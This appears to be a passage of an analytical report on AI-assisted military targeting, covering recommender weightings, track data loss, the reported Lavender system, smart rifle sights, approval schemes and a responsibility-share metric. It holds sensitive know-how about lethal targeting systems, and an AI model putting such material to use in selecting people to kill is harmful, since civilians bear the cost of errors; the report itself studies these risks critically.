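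*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested another remedy, feedback intended to bring people's trust into line with the adviser's performance. The feedback did not improve how accurately they used the advice, nor did it add to the benefit of transparency. This is hard to reconcile with the Canadian result that telling people the true reliability was enough. One possible explanation is that people cannot easily work out a device's overall reliability themselves, so being given the figure helps, whereas being told that one case is doubtful helps only if they can find out more about that case.

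Tatasciore and colleagues' results fit this explanation. A soldier who sees a low score knows to be careful but not what to check. If the label for the figure behind the wall read "long object, possibly a rifle; no friendly reply" instead of "enemy, 0.82", the soldier could look at the object through a better sight and radio the neighbouring platoon. The longer label takes more time to read, so a faded symbol would be better for a soldier with two seconds to spare. A display could combine the two by always showing the symbol and giving the reasons when the soldier presses a button.

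A score can also hide the reason for doubt. The software may give a person a score of 0.5 because it has detected both a rifle and a friendly helmet, or because it has detected almost nothing. In the first case the soldier should try to resolve the contradiction, and in the second he should wait for a better view. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* proposes a method for long-range targeting that is meant to show users such differences. Models of this type can leave some belief undivided between "friend" and "enemy". For example, the software can assign 0.2 to "enemy", 0.1 to "friend" and the remaining 0.7 to "either", which shows that most of the evidence is still missing.

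Uncertainty is easily lost when computers pass labels to one another. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* points out that military data links such as Link 16 can pass on only the final identification, so the recipient cannot assess its basis. A drone's computer might label a man "enemy" with a score of 0.6. If only the word reaches the squad, every headset will show a plain red "enemy", and five soldiers may mistake the single label for five separate confirmations. According to the paper, it is preferable for systems to exchange the underlying evidence. On a headset, this could be a short note that the label came from one drone camera four minutes ago, so the soldiers would know that nobody on the ground had yet identified the man.

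## Recommendations: ranked targets and proposed actions

Even with a correct label, the soldier must still decide whether to shoot, whom to shoot first and whether to wait. A recommender is software that suggests what to do, for example by ranking targets, proposing a weapon or urging the user to act. Recommenders are a kind of decision-support system, a category of software that has existed since the 1970s. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), early decision-support systems relied on intricate decision trees, whereas newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. Armies run recommenders mainly in headquarters, but a headset could show the results as numbers beside the targets or as an arrow pointing to one target.

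### How a list gets its order

A simple recommender starts with targets that other software has already marked and labelled. It describes each one by a few features, such as the danger it poses to the unit, and gives each feature a value from 0 to 1. It then multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃,

where each x is the value of a feature and each w is its weight. Finally, it sorts the targets by score and drops those below a cut-off.

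Suppose a platoon faces a gunman on the roof of a block of flats, a mortar crew in an orchard and a command truck beside a row of shops. The features are danger to the platoon, importance to the enemy and distance from civilians, where 1 means no civilians are near. In the morning, a staff officer sets the weights at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the afternoon, the brigade wants to disrupt the enemy's command, so the officer changes the weights to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The cut-off is 0.45.

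| Target | Danger | Importance | Distance from civilians | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunman | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.62 (second) | 0.44 (dropped) |
| Mortar crew | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 (first) | 0.66 (second) |
| Command truck | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.50 (third) | 0.68 (first) |

Nothing on the ground has changed, but the truck has moved from last to first on the list, and the man who most endangers the platoon has disappeared from it. A soldier who sees only the list may assume that the gunman has left the roof or been shot. The officer's change may be sensible for the brigade, but the soldier can't judge whether it is sensible for the platoon without knowing that it happened.

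Adding up features also lets one feature offset another. The truck has people close by in both rankings, but its importance still puts it at the top. The law requires attackers to weigh civilian harm against military advantage for each particular attack, whereas a fixed weight of 0.2 applies the same trade-off to a rifle shot and an artillery barrage. A designer could instead remove every target with civilians nearby from the ranking and send it to a person.

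A ranking can hide doubts about identity in the same way. If the software's confidence is 95% for the mortar crew but only 60% that the truck belongs to the enemy, a score that leaves out confidence will still put the truck first, and the ranking won't show the soldier how uncertain the truck's identification is.

### Showing the situation or proposing the action

One remedy would be to show the soldier the features without the ranking. Aviation researchers call this a status display, as opposed to a command display, which proposes what to do.

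Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared status and command displays for pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Ice on the wing and ice on the tailplane can both cause a stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite, since the pilot pushes the nose down in one case and pulls back in the other. In the study, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display telling them how to respond. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who report on the wider project, add that the aid was right 70% of the time.

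Pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% with correct information, and 89% with wrong information. These percentages combine the two displays, but Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information harmed performance most with the command display and when the pilots did not know the type of icing.

If the percentages apply to all approaches alike, an aid that is right 70% of the time leads to stalls in 0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%, or about 39% of cases, which is worse than having no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to break even, and perhaps more, because people tend to check a reliable machine less.

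Sarter and Schroeder prefer status displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues are a little more favourable to command displays, which they think may suit an urgent problem such as a stall even if the advice is sometimes wrong. They recommend a status display when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or the user has more time. On that reasoning, a soldier deciding whether to shoot a person should usually get a status display. Unlike the pilot of a stalling aircraft, who must act at once, the soldier can often take cover. A command display suits the advice to take cover, because following it needlessly does little harm.

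In two experiments with military tasks, an aid's errors did more harm when it recommended actions than when it only provided information. In 1990 Crocoll and Coury gave participants in a simulated air-defence task either the identity of an aircraft or a recommendation about engaging it. Both helped when they were correct, but wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong identifications. In 2007 Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman asked participants to choose which friendly units should engage which enemy units. With an aid that was right 80% of the time, the aid's errors reduced accuracy more when it proposed choices than when it only organised the information.

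Wrong labels remain a concern despite these results. An operator with orders to fire on hostile aircraft has little left to decide once the display shows "hostile", so in practice a status display can differ little from a command display. The difference is greater when the status display shows the evidence, such as the aircraft's height, speed and radio signals.

### Where the cost of errors may jump

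A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments to examine whether more automation generally helps people while it works and hurts them when it fails. Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems from least to most automated and used Kendall's tau to compare this order with how well people did. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if they are exactly reversed, and 0 if they are unrelated.

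With more automation, performance was better while the machine worked (an average tau of 0.51) and worse after it failed (−0.34). People also tended to be less aware of the situation (−0.29). Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall farther.

The researchers then looked at the six experiments that compared help with analysis to help with choosing an action, roughly the step from labelling to recommending. The figures were larger in magnitude, at 0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 for breakdowns. They suggest that people who choose their own actions keep a better grasp of the situation, and recommend leaving people some part in both choosing and acting where a failure would be serious.

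The −0.90 is weaker evidence of a sudden jump in harm than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. It also refers to machines that stopped completely, so people had to carry on by hand. A recommender that wrongly ranks a farmer as the top target keeps running, and nothing warns the soldier to take over. The meta-analysis put cases of people following wrong advice in its awareness category, where the overall link was weaker. Most of the experiments used students.

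Jamieson and Skraaning consider the selection of the 18 experiments reasonable but doubt that such data can predict performance in any fairly complex system. A headquarters with dozens of people and several intelligence feeds is more complex than a student at a simulator. The experiments on icing and targeting still give good reason to expect wrong proposals to do more harm than wrong descriptions. The size of the difference would depend on the unit, the weapon and the time available.

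### Changing a decision to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people change their minds when a machine disagrees with them. In the first experiment, 135 university students flew a simulated drone to 12 places. At each, they saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to say which symbol it had carried.

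A robot then gave its opinion. The student answered again, heard from the robot once more, and either fired a missile or left. The experimenters had shown the students pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so they would take the task seriously. The students did not know that the robot could not analyse the pictures. It disagreed in half the trials regardless of who was right.

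A second experiment repeated the task online with 423 American adults.

| | Students | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First identifications that were correct | 72% | 65% |
| Identifications changed after the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Decisions to fire or hold fire that went against the first identification after the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Identifications that were correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

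Almost nobody changed an answer when the robot agreed. When it disagreed, its appearance made little difference. Online participants changed 68% of their identifications when the robot was a humanoid with a face and gestures, and 65% when it was a plain machine that used a text box. A headset that displays its advice as text could therefore be about as persuasive as a talking robot.

The students did not follow the robot blindly, as they were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones. If they had changed 58% of their answers regardless of whether they were right, about 46% would have been correct afterwards, not 54%. Holbrook and colleagues report the same tendency online, but this is hard to reconcile with the 41%, since even indiscriminate changes at the reported rate should have left about 45% correct. Participants in both experiments were also less willing to change "civilian"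 to "enemy" than the reverse, which is reassuring if it carries over to real attacks.

The experiments differ from a soldier's situation in more ways than the choice of participants. The symbols had disappeared by the time the robot spoke, so participants couldn't re-examine them, and nobody learned afterwards who had been right. Participants were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and those online rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Anyone who believes that has good reason to follow the robot, but it is troubling that they believed it on so little evidence. The robot had introduced itself as able to process such images but fallible, and its advice was no better than chance.

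The West Point cadets, who could still examine the aircraft they were judging, followed wrong advice far less often. The two tasks and groups differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast fits the view that people resist bad advice when they have independent evidence and know how to use it. Holbrook and colleagues suggest the same safeguards as for labels, delaying the advice or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, though the task was planning healthy meals.

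Their experiments also had no human adviser, so they cannot show whether people defer to machines in particular. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared robot and human advisers in a study of 62 US military cadets. For three months, 41 worked with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one in a simulated command post. Each cadet then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which here meant sacrificing civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human.

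When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 cadets changed again. The cadets were weighing millions of lives on paper, not identifying anyone, and no group answered repeatedly without advice, so some may have changed their answers on second thought. Still, the experiment casts doubt on whether replacing a machine adviser with a human one would solve the problem. It also shows how much the adviser's goal matters, since a recommender set to minimise total deaths and one set to protect civilians could lead the same officer to different decisions, much as the change of weights did in the platoon's list.

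### The case for recommending

These risks can be worth taking only because human staffs sometimes choose badly or too late. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff make this case for the US Army in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*. They expect a war against a major power to present thousands of targets a day, many of them vehicles that threaten American forces and keep moving. Staffs plan many strikes 24 to 96 hours ahead, and such vehicles have probably moved by the time of the strike. If the enemy completes its targeting process faster, soldiers die while their own headquarters is still sorting targets.

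Suppose sensors detect 1,000 possible targets and ten analysts each review one per minute. Reviewing them all takes 100 minutes, and a rocket launcher that could kill a company of soldiers might drive away while the analysts look at hundreds of empty trucks. A ranked list puts the launcher in front of an analyst first, even if the software decides nothing else, and lets people spend their time on the difficult cases.

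Software also doesn't get tired. An analyst who has looked at images for ten hours may forget to check a map of protected sites or fail to notice that a friendly unit has moved. A program can repeat both checks for every target and every weapon. Lowrance and colleagues argue that a program with current positions of friendly forces and a three-dimensional map could quickly estimate whether a strike is likely to cause unintended harm. It could then propose a smaller weapon, another firing position or no strike. Such a recommender might save civilians whom an exhausted staff would have killed. Despite their warnings, Holbrook and colleagues accept that AI advice may save lives where software outperforms people, and they attribute some civilian deaths in past drone strikes to human bias.

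Lowrance and colleagues propose a program that varies the amount of human checking to gain speed without giving up control. The amount depends on the software's confidence in the target, the risk the commander will accept, the unit the software has chosen to fire, and the likelihood of hitting civilians or friendly troops. Targets that satisfy the program's rules skip the earlier reviews, and the others wait for an analyst. A person always gives the final approval.

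The weak point is the information available to the approving officer. If an analyst has checked the image, the officer has at least one human judgement as well as the software's output. If the target skipped that review, the officer has only the software's detection, choice of weapon and estimate of civilian harm, and an error in the detection can carry through to the other two. Doing the missing check at the end would bring back the queue. Lowrance and colleagues suggest spreading approvals over more officers and sending some to less busy headquarters, which would help if those officers also have time to look at the image.

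They also acknowledge two limits. Only analysts who search the raw images without cues from the software can find the targets it has missed. And officers today usually confirm by hand that a strike is clear of friendly forces, probably because they do not trust the existing systems to be up to date. A map that is an hour old can show a crowded street as empty, and a program that relies on it will keep repeating that mistake. There is therefore a stronger case for using recommenders to order the queue and flag reasons not to strike than to send targets forward without review.

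### Recommenders in use

The US Army's V Corps is trying out a system of this type under the name Project Talon. Soldiers of the 41st Field Artillery Brigade used it in an exercise at Fort Knox in March 2026. *AI on the Frontline*, an Army video report (Blanco, 2026), describes software in the operations centre that analyses data from many sources and identifies and recommends targets. According to the report, a soldier always makes the final decision. The report also claims that long-range fire will be faster and more precise, but gives no error rates, times or numbers of rejected targets to support this.

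The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and it grew into a system that combines detections from many sensors on one map. In February 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that its algorithms had helped to narrow down targets for more than 85 American air strikes in Iraq and Syria, with people checking the results. She also said that the command had tried an AI tool for suggesting weapons and plans of attack, and that it frequently fell short. Her admission is credible because she was speaking under her own name about a tool her command might have wanted to praise, though newer tools may do better.

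Companies' descriptions of their own products call for more caution. Palantir says that another of its products, MetaConstellation, can alert users when data match rules they have set and lets them question its recommendations in plain English. Wood and colleagues note that journalists often seem to repeat the company's marketing without scrutiny. Being able to ask for reasons would help an officer facing a ranked list, provided the reply reflects how the software actually produced the ranking.

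The most serious allegations concern Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli military has described a system called the Gospel, which quickly recommends targets for an analyst to compare with a human identification. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* reported on a second system, Lavender, that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. The report said Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. It said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although an internal check had found the system wrong in about 10% of cases.

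These figures, including the review time, come from six Israeli intelligence officers whom the magazine did not name. The military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful and meets the military's rules. The denial doesn't settle what happened in practice, because analysts can treat a scored list from a database as a recommendation, and busy officers may not have made the required checks. The six officers may also have seen only some units or some weeks of the war.

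If the magazine's numbers are right, the list included about 3,700 people the system wrongly marked, and spending 20 seconds on every name would have taken about 206 hours of work. An officer can confirm a man's sex in that time but can hardly examine the intelligence behind his score. Records of how long officers spent on each name, which other sources they opened and how many targets they rejected could show whose account is closer to the truth. Neither the military nor the magazine has published such records.

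## From a marked target to a shot

After an officer approves a target on a list, information about it still has to reach a soldier, a drone or a gun that can hit it. A military network sends this information as a track, a record of one object that software updates as new observations arrive. Whoever shoots often sees only the track, not the picture the software used to make it.

### What a track carries

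A box on a headset marks an object in one camera's view. To share it, the software calculates the object's position on the ground from the camera's location and the direction and distance to the object. Other displays can then draw a symbol at that position. The idea is more than ten years old. Defense One's *Why DARPA’s Augmented Reality Software Is Better Than Google Glass* (2014) quotes a developer of a display, built for the Pentagon's research agency, that let users tag fixed places on the ground and share information.

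Unlike a tag on a building, a track of a person soon becomes wrong unless a sensor keeps following them. Anduril's *Publish entities to Lattice*, a guide for programmers who connect equipment to the company's network, includes a sample track of a person that expires ten minutes after the last update from its source. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, the person could be 840 metres away by then. The sample is only an illustration, and the program that accompanies it sends an update every second. But if a drone loses sight of a man behind a house, the updates stop, and with these settings his symbol could stay at his last reported position for ten minutes, even if he has walked away.

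Tracks also have a disposition field, with values such as "assumed friendly", "suspicious" and "hostile". According to Anduril's guide, the machine that reports a track usually assesses its disposition too, and may change it from suspicious to hostile as more information comes in. The sample has no image and no confidence score. Anduril requires every track to have a type, a location and a disposition. Its programmers' reference lists the data's source as optional, although the guide's examples include one. Docs.rs' *lattice-sdk 0.1.1*, a code package for the same network, has an optional field for a quality score from 0 to 15. On military data links, such a score usually grades how precisely sensors know a position, so a high score would not mean that the person is an enemy.

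Consider the figure behind the wall again, this time seen by a drone whose network passes on only the required fields:

| Where the information is | What a person there can see | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Drone's computer | A blurred long object, scored 0.6 as a rifle | Nothing yet |
| Shared track | "Person, suspicious" and a position | The image and the score |
| Squad's headsets | A coloured symbol beside the wall | Any sign that one drone supplied it |
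| Headquarters, after shots nearby | "Person, hostile" | The reason for the change |
| Armed drone | A position and a task | Any trace of doubt |

The people furthest from the evidence see the most definite wording and have the fewest ways to check it, even though each step leading to this is reasonable on its own. The drone's computer has to choose one of the permitted values, and soldiers don't want a paragraph of caveats displayed beside every wall.

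Sending the picture with the track would help, but it uses radio capacity. A text record like Anduril's sample needs less than a kilobyte, while a small still picture might need 20. A field radio that carries 50 kilobits per second would take about three seconds to send the picture. That is too long for every track but acceptable for the few that somebody is about to attack. The network could fetch the picture, the time and the original score for those tracks just before the attack.

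### One camera, several witnesses

Sharing can also make weak evidence look strong. In the earlier example of a town where 1 person in 100 is hostile, an "enemy" label is 0.90/0.05, or 18, times as likely for a hostile person as for anyone else, so one label multiplies the odds that a person is hostile by 18. If n sensors with unrelated errors all produce the same label, the odds become

18ⁿ / 99,

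which means a 15% chance that the person is hostile after one label, 77% after two and 98% after three. Now suppose that one drone labels a man, and three soldiers who see the label on their headsets each report an enemy by radio. The chance is still 15%. An officer who takes these for three separate sightings will be almost certain of something that is wrong five times out of six.

Software that merges reports can make the same mistake. Anduril's format can record that two tracks concern the same object, which helps prevent one man from appearing as two on the map. This does not show whether two reports about him came from the same camera. To determine that, the software needs a record of the sensor that first detected him, not just the headset that passed the report on.

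People give too much weight to repeated claims from a single source, even when they know the source is the same. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave 240 American adults invented news articles about Japan's economy. Some participants read four optimistic articles citing four different experts, some read four that all cited the same expert, and some read only one. Everybody also read one pessimistic article. Participants who read four optimistic articles were more confident that the economy would keep improving than those who read one, by 15 points out of 100 when the articles cited different experts and by 13 when they cited the same expert. Participants could generally identify the experts afterwards, so they had not simply overlooked the repetition.

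The result was quite different when the articles concerned a bear on a school campus. Four articles based on four students raised confidence by 23 points compared with one article, but four articles based on one student raised it by only 4. People seem to discount repetition when they know that only one person was there to look. A report that a man is standing behind a wall is like the bear sighting, but a report that he is hostile is more like the economic forecast because it is an inference, and an officer may assume that each soldier who repeats it has judged for himself.

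The participants were civilians reading at leisure, while soldiers learn to ask who saw what. But the participants could also see the sources' names, so printing the source beside each symbol may not be enough. When Yousif and colleagues asked people to identify the sources just before judging the economy, the repeated expert was only 3 points less persuasive than separate experts. Merging the reports into one symbol and stating the number of original observers would probably work better.

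### Orders by gaze and voice

A track leads to an attack when a person or program assigns it to a weapon. On Anduril's network, a machine's task can have a track as its objective, according to Anduril's *create task*. The task need not be an attack. The sample drone in the company's guide offers a single task, visual identification, so a squad that doubts a symbol could send a drone to check it before firing a missile. A person may not have been involved in identifying the target until that check. Anduril's *Principles* describes how the company's early Sentry towers sorted suspected threats "independent of a human operator".

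Anduril wants soldiers to command machines without working through menus. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Teams Up With Anduril to Make AI-Powered Military Products* (2025) quotes the partners' aim of "intuitive control of autonomous platforms on the battlefield". In May 2026 MIT Technology Review reported a plan for ordering drone strikes by eye-tracking and voice. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of the article, a soldier would speak normally, for instance to call for a casualty's evacuation, and a language model would translate the words into commands for machines. The models are Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude. Later, eye movements and light touches on the device could replace speech. The models have to run on the soldier's own equipment because the front line has no 5G network, so they will probably be smaller and make more errors in interpreting orders.

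Gaze control would let soldiers keep their hands on their rifles and their eyes on the scene, an advantage over a tablet. Gaze is a natural way to point but a bad way to signal agreement, because people look longest at things they have not yet made up their minds about. An eye tracker that is off by 1 degree can also pick the wrong man in a group at 300 metres. A designer might correct for this by having the system select the marked object nearest to the soldier's gaze, but that could make a marked farmer easier to select than an unmarked gunman.

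Spoken commands can be ambiguous. "Take the one by the truck" is clear to a teammate who is looking at the same truck, but a program may find two men beside it, or two trucks. Artillery units guard against misunderstandings by reading orders back before firing. A headset could do the same by showing "Drone 2, strike man at north wall, one camera, 40 seconds old" and waiting for the soldier to confirm with a separate button press. This would add a second or two, but it would give the soldier a chance to notice that the program has chosen the wrong wall.

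### Choosing the target and timing the shot

When the weapon is the soldier's own rifle, a computer can leave the choice of target to the soldier and take over the moment of firing. The British Army's SMASH sight works this way. Smart Shooter's *SMASH 3000* (2026), the maker's brochure, lists four steps called aim, suggest, lock and fire. With details from Cox (2020), in *This 'Guaranteed Hit' Tech Could Be Added to Army’s Next-Gen Squad Weapon*, and from Wasserbly (2023), they amount to this:

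1. The soldier aims and holds down a button on the front of the rifle.
2. The software finds possible targets in the sight picture and draws a box around them.
3. The soldier releases the button to lock on to a target, and the sight shows where to aim.
4. The soldier keeps the trigger pulled and moves the crosshair to that point. The rifle fires once the computer calculates a hit.

The delay makes up for two common causes of a miss, an unsteady aim and a moving target. A rifle bullet needs roughly 0.4 seconds to travel 300 metres, and a man running at 3 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in that time. The sight therefore calculates a point ahead of him and delays the shot until the swaying barrel lines up with it.

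In the brochure's sample results, trainees and experienced shooters both hit a moving target at 100 metres with 80% of their first rounds. With an ordinary red-dot sight, neither group hit it with more than 20%. Smart Shooter does not state how many people or shots the test involved. It also promises a first-round hit, but one first round in five missed. A large improvement is still plausible, and in a street it could protect bystanders from stray bullets.

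Straight Arrow News' *New weapon system aims to make every shot count* quotes Scott Thompson, who runs the company's American subsidiary. He says the soldier decides to engage and presses the button, and the computer then holds the round until it has a "100% solution". This division of labour is reasonable if the soldier has already identified the person. But the software suggests targets before the lock, so a box can influence whom the soldier chooses, as marks on a headset do. Tracking software can also jump from one person to another when they cross paths. If that happens after the soldier has pulled the trigger, the software changes who is shot at, although it was meant only to time the shot.

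A shot can become unlawful while the computer waits for the barrel to line up with the target. If the man drops his weapon and raises his hands during that time, the aim is unaffected, so the soldier has to notice and release the trigger. A soldier who needs half a second to react will be too late if the barrel lines up after a quarter of a second. With an ordinary rifle, the shot comes almost immediately after the soldier's last look, but here the delay is unpredictable. The delay can also help, because releasing the trigger during it cancels a shot that an ordinary rifle would already have fired. Cox adds that the soldier can fire without the lock at any time.

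AIMLOCK, a system the US Army has described, goes further by moving the barrel. The weapon floats inside a frame whose motors keep it pointed at the target when the soldier shakes or when the vehicle or target moves. According to the US Army's *Automatic targeting system sets sights on improving hit probability*, a person must still pull the trigger, but the system "largely takes the Soldier out of the loop". The phrase refers to aiming, but the soldier does lose one way to stop a shot. With SMASH, a soldier who has second thoughts can also prevent the shot by moving the crosshair away, but AIMLOCK would correct for that movement.

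### Approval, batches and silence

Holding down the trigger is an unusually good form of consent because it applies to one target and ends when the soldier lets go. Orders to drones and distant guns rarely work this way. A person may approve each target, approve a group of targets, or let a countdown run out without objecting.

| Form of consent | What starts the attack | If the person is distracted | If the radio link fails |
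|---|---|---|---|
| Active approval | Approval of this target | The weapon waits | The weapon waits |
| Approval of a batch | One approval for the group | Unexamined targets go through | Approved attacks may continue with no way to recall them |
| Silence | The end of the countdown | The attack goes ahead | The attack goes ahead |

Radio links often fail in war because each side jams the other's. When a weapon needs active approval to fire, jamming protects the target, which is a serious military disadvantage. Under consent by silence, a missing reply could mean either that the soldier agrees or that the question never reached them.

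A person can actively approve a batch of targets while knowing little about most of them. If 3 of the 20 tracks in a batch are civilians, an officer who opens 5 at random before approving the batch has about a 60% chance of finding at least one of the civilians and less than a 1% chance of finding all three. If he finds one, the sensible response is to stop and open the rest. He is less likely to do this if the display only lets him delete that track and approve the other 19.

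The wording of a batch approval also affects who can be attacked. Approving "these 20 tracks" limits the attack to people whom somebody could have examined, while approving "every armed man in the orchard" also covers someone who walks in afterward, which leaves the choice of target to the software. A single approval is reasonable for 20 incoming drones, as it is for incoming rockets. For people on the ground, a batch should at least consist of named tracks, with an approval that expires after a few minutes and a working way to stop each attack.

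### How sure the software would have to be

Researchers at the US Army's Armaments Center have asked soldiers how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its output. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports four questionnaires that soldiers, most of them American, answered online or after exercises between December 2023 and September 2024. In one, 22 respondents said how confident the AI would have to be at different phases of an attack on a person, a four-legged robot or a vehicle. In a pilot version, 10 respondents answered for scenarios under two sets of orders. "Weapons tight" normally allows fire only at targets identified as hostile, and "weapons free" at anything not identified as friendly.

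When asked about particular targets and phases, soldiers wanted the AI to report at least 60% confidence, and the average was 70 to 80%. Mezzacappa and colleagues give no separate figures for the phases, the targets or the two sets of orders, so the results do not show whether soldiers demanded more certainty for shooting than for following a target, or more for a person than for a robot.

The samples are also very small, as the researchers warn. If individual answers typically differed from the average by 20 points, an average from 22 people would be uncertain by about 9 points either way, and one from 10 people by about 14.

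An average of 75% would be alarmingly low for a decision to kill, because even if the AI's confidence were accurate, one in four targets at that level would be wrong. Under the earlier rule for weighing errors, firing at 75% makes sense only if shooting the wrong person is no more than three times as bad as letting an enemy go. Many respondents probably did not mean that 75% was enough to fire, because the average includes earlier and less drastic actions. In free-text answers about telling friend from foe, soldiers asked for at least 90% accuracy, and some wanted 100% for friendly troops and civilians.

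Some respondents would never use autonomous weapons, some insisted on human permission or a human trigger pull, and others accepted the AI's decisions on identifying and engaging targets. They were generally more comfortable with AI for detection and surveillance. They also wanted emergency stops that work throughout an attack, and information on how the system had told friend from foe and how often it had failed on similar missions. Mezzacappa and colleagues concede that the questionnaires should have distinguished more clearly between partly and fully autonomous weapons, and recommend asking soldiers about systems they have actually used.

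A soldier can apply a confidence threshold only if the network sends something to compare with it. Someone who would act only at 90% cannot apply that rule to a track that arrives marked "hostile" with no score or picture. The safest reading of that symbol is that some machine has flagged a possible threat.

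## Measuring how much of the decision is the soldier's

If a headset records each label and what the soldier then did, an analyst can calculate how closely the soldier's decisions followed the labels. Douer and Meyer (2018), two engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposed a method for this in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They calculate the human responsibility share, which is the proportion, from 0 to 1, of the variation in decisions that the machine's output does not explain.

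Douer and Meyer separate role responsibility, the duties for which a person must answer, from causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to what happens. Their number measures only causal responsibility. A soldier can have a duty to check every target and still contribute almost nothing to the choice of which targets the unit attacks.

### Uncertainty with and without the label

The method uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Imagine a colleague who can't see the field and has to guess, one figure at a time, whether the soldier engages. If the soldier engages every figure, the colleague is never in doubt and the entropy is 0. If the soldier engages half of them in no pattern, each guess is as uncertain as a coin toss, and the entropy is 1 bit. In general, if the soldier engages a fraction p of the figures, the entropy of the soldier's choice X is

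H(X) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

For a soldier who engages 20% of figures, this is 0.72 bits. It is less than 1 because the colleague would be right 80% of the time by always guessing "holds fire".

Now the colleague learns the machine's label, Y, before each guess. The uncertainty that remains is the conditional entropy, H(X|Y). To find it, the analyst calculates the entropy separately for the figures labelled as targets and for the rest, then averages the two results according to how many figures are in each group. The human share is

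share = H(X|Y) / H(X).

The share is 0 if the label lets the colleague predict every choice, and 1 if the label doesn't help at all.

Suppose that a machine labels 200 of 1,000 figures as targets, and two soldiers respond differently to the same labels:

| Step | First soldier | Second soldier |
|---|---|---|
| Engages labelled figures | 190 of 200 (95%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Engages other figures | 16 of 800 (2%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
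| Engages overall | 20.6% | 20% |
| Entropy of all choices | 0.734 | 0.722 |
| Entropy among labelled figures | 0.286 | 0.971 |
| Entropy among other figures | 0.141 | 0.469 |
| Conditional entropy | 0.2 × 0.286 + 0.8 × 0.141 = 0.170 | 0.2 × 0.971 + 0.8 × 0.469 = 0.569 |
| Share | 0.170 / 0.734 = 0.23 | 0.569 / 0.722 = 0.79 |

The soldiers engage almost the same number of figures, but the second soldier's share is more than three times as large. He departed from the labels 160 times, sparing 80 labelled figures and engaging 80 unlabelled ones. His share is 0.79 whether or not those departures were correct, so the larger share does not make him the better soldier. He made no mistakes if the machine was wrong every time he departed from it and right otherwise, but if the machine was right throughout, he let 80 fighters go and shot at 80 people he should have spared.

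The general formula accounts for everything the machine measured, inferred and chose, not just its label. It also uses the action carried out instead of the soldier's choice, which matters if the machine can override the soldier. If it can't, the action and the choice are the same, and the simple formula is enough.

### Why the last word can count for little

Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a simplified weapon that finds every object in an area, labels each one as a target or not, and attacks if a person decides to engage. Targets make up 20% of the objects. The person can reject any label and can also engage objects the machine labeled as non-targets. The person and the machine each have a sensitivity (d′ in signal detection theory), which Douer and Meyer varied from 0.6 (poor) to 3 (good).

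The imagined person is an ideal user who knows exactly how good the machine is. This user demands less evidence before engaging an object that the machine has labelled as a target, and more before engaging one that it has not. The better the machine, the further apart these two thresholds should be, until the user's own view rarely changes the decision. The results depend mainly on how the two sensitivities compare:

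| Machine's sensitivity relative to the person's | Human share |
|---|---|
| Less than one third | Almost 1 |
| Equal, both poor | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Equal, both good | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| More than double | Below 0.2 |
| More than triple | Close to 0 |

The soldier's share of the decision is often low even when the soldier decides every case, because someone who sees much less well than the machine gets the best results by nearly always accepting its output. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop is misleading, since that person can be blamed for outcomes they barely affect.

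Their conclusion is correct for the case they describe, but it depends on the machine being better than the soldier. They predict that future weapons will "almost certainly outperform humans" at tasks such as telling combatants from non-combatants, but give no measurements to support this. A drone working from a blurred image may be much worse at this than a soldier who has watched the house for an hour, and the soldier's share in the same table would then be close to 100%.

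The person's share of the decision also rises if the person and the machine's designers disagree about how bad different errors are. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the person and both use similar thresholds, the share is below 0.1. It rises to between 0.4 and 0.5 if the person's threshold for evidence is more than ten times the machine's, or less than a tenth of it. A soldier who considers killing a civilian far worse than the programmers did should therefore rely less on the machine's labels, even if the machine is the better detector.

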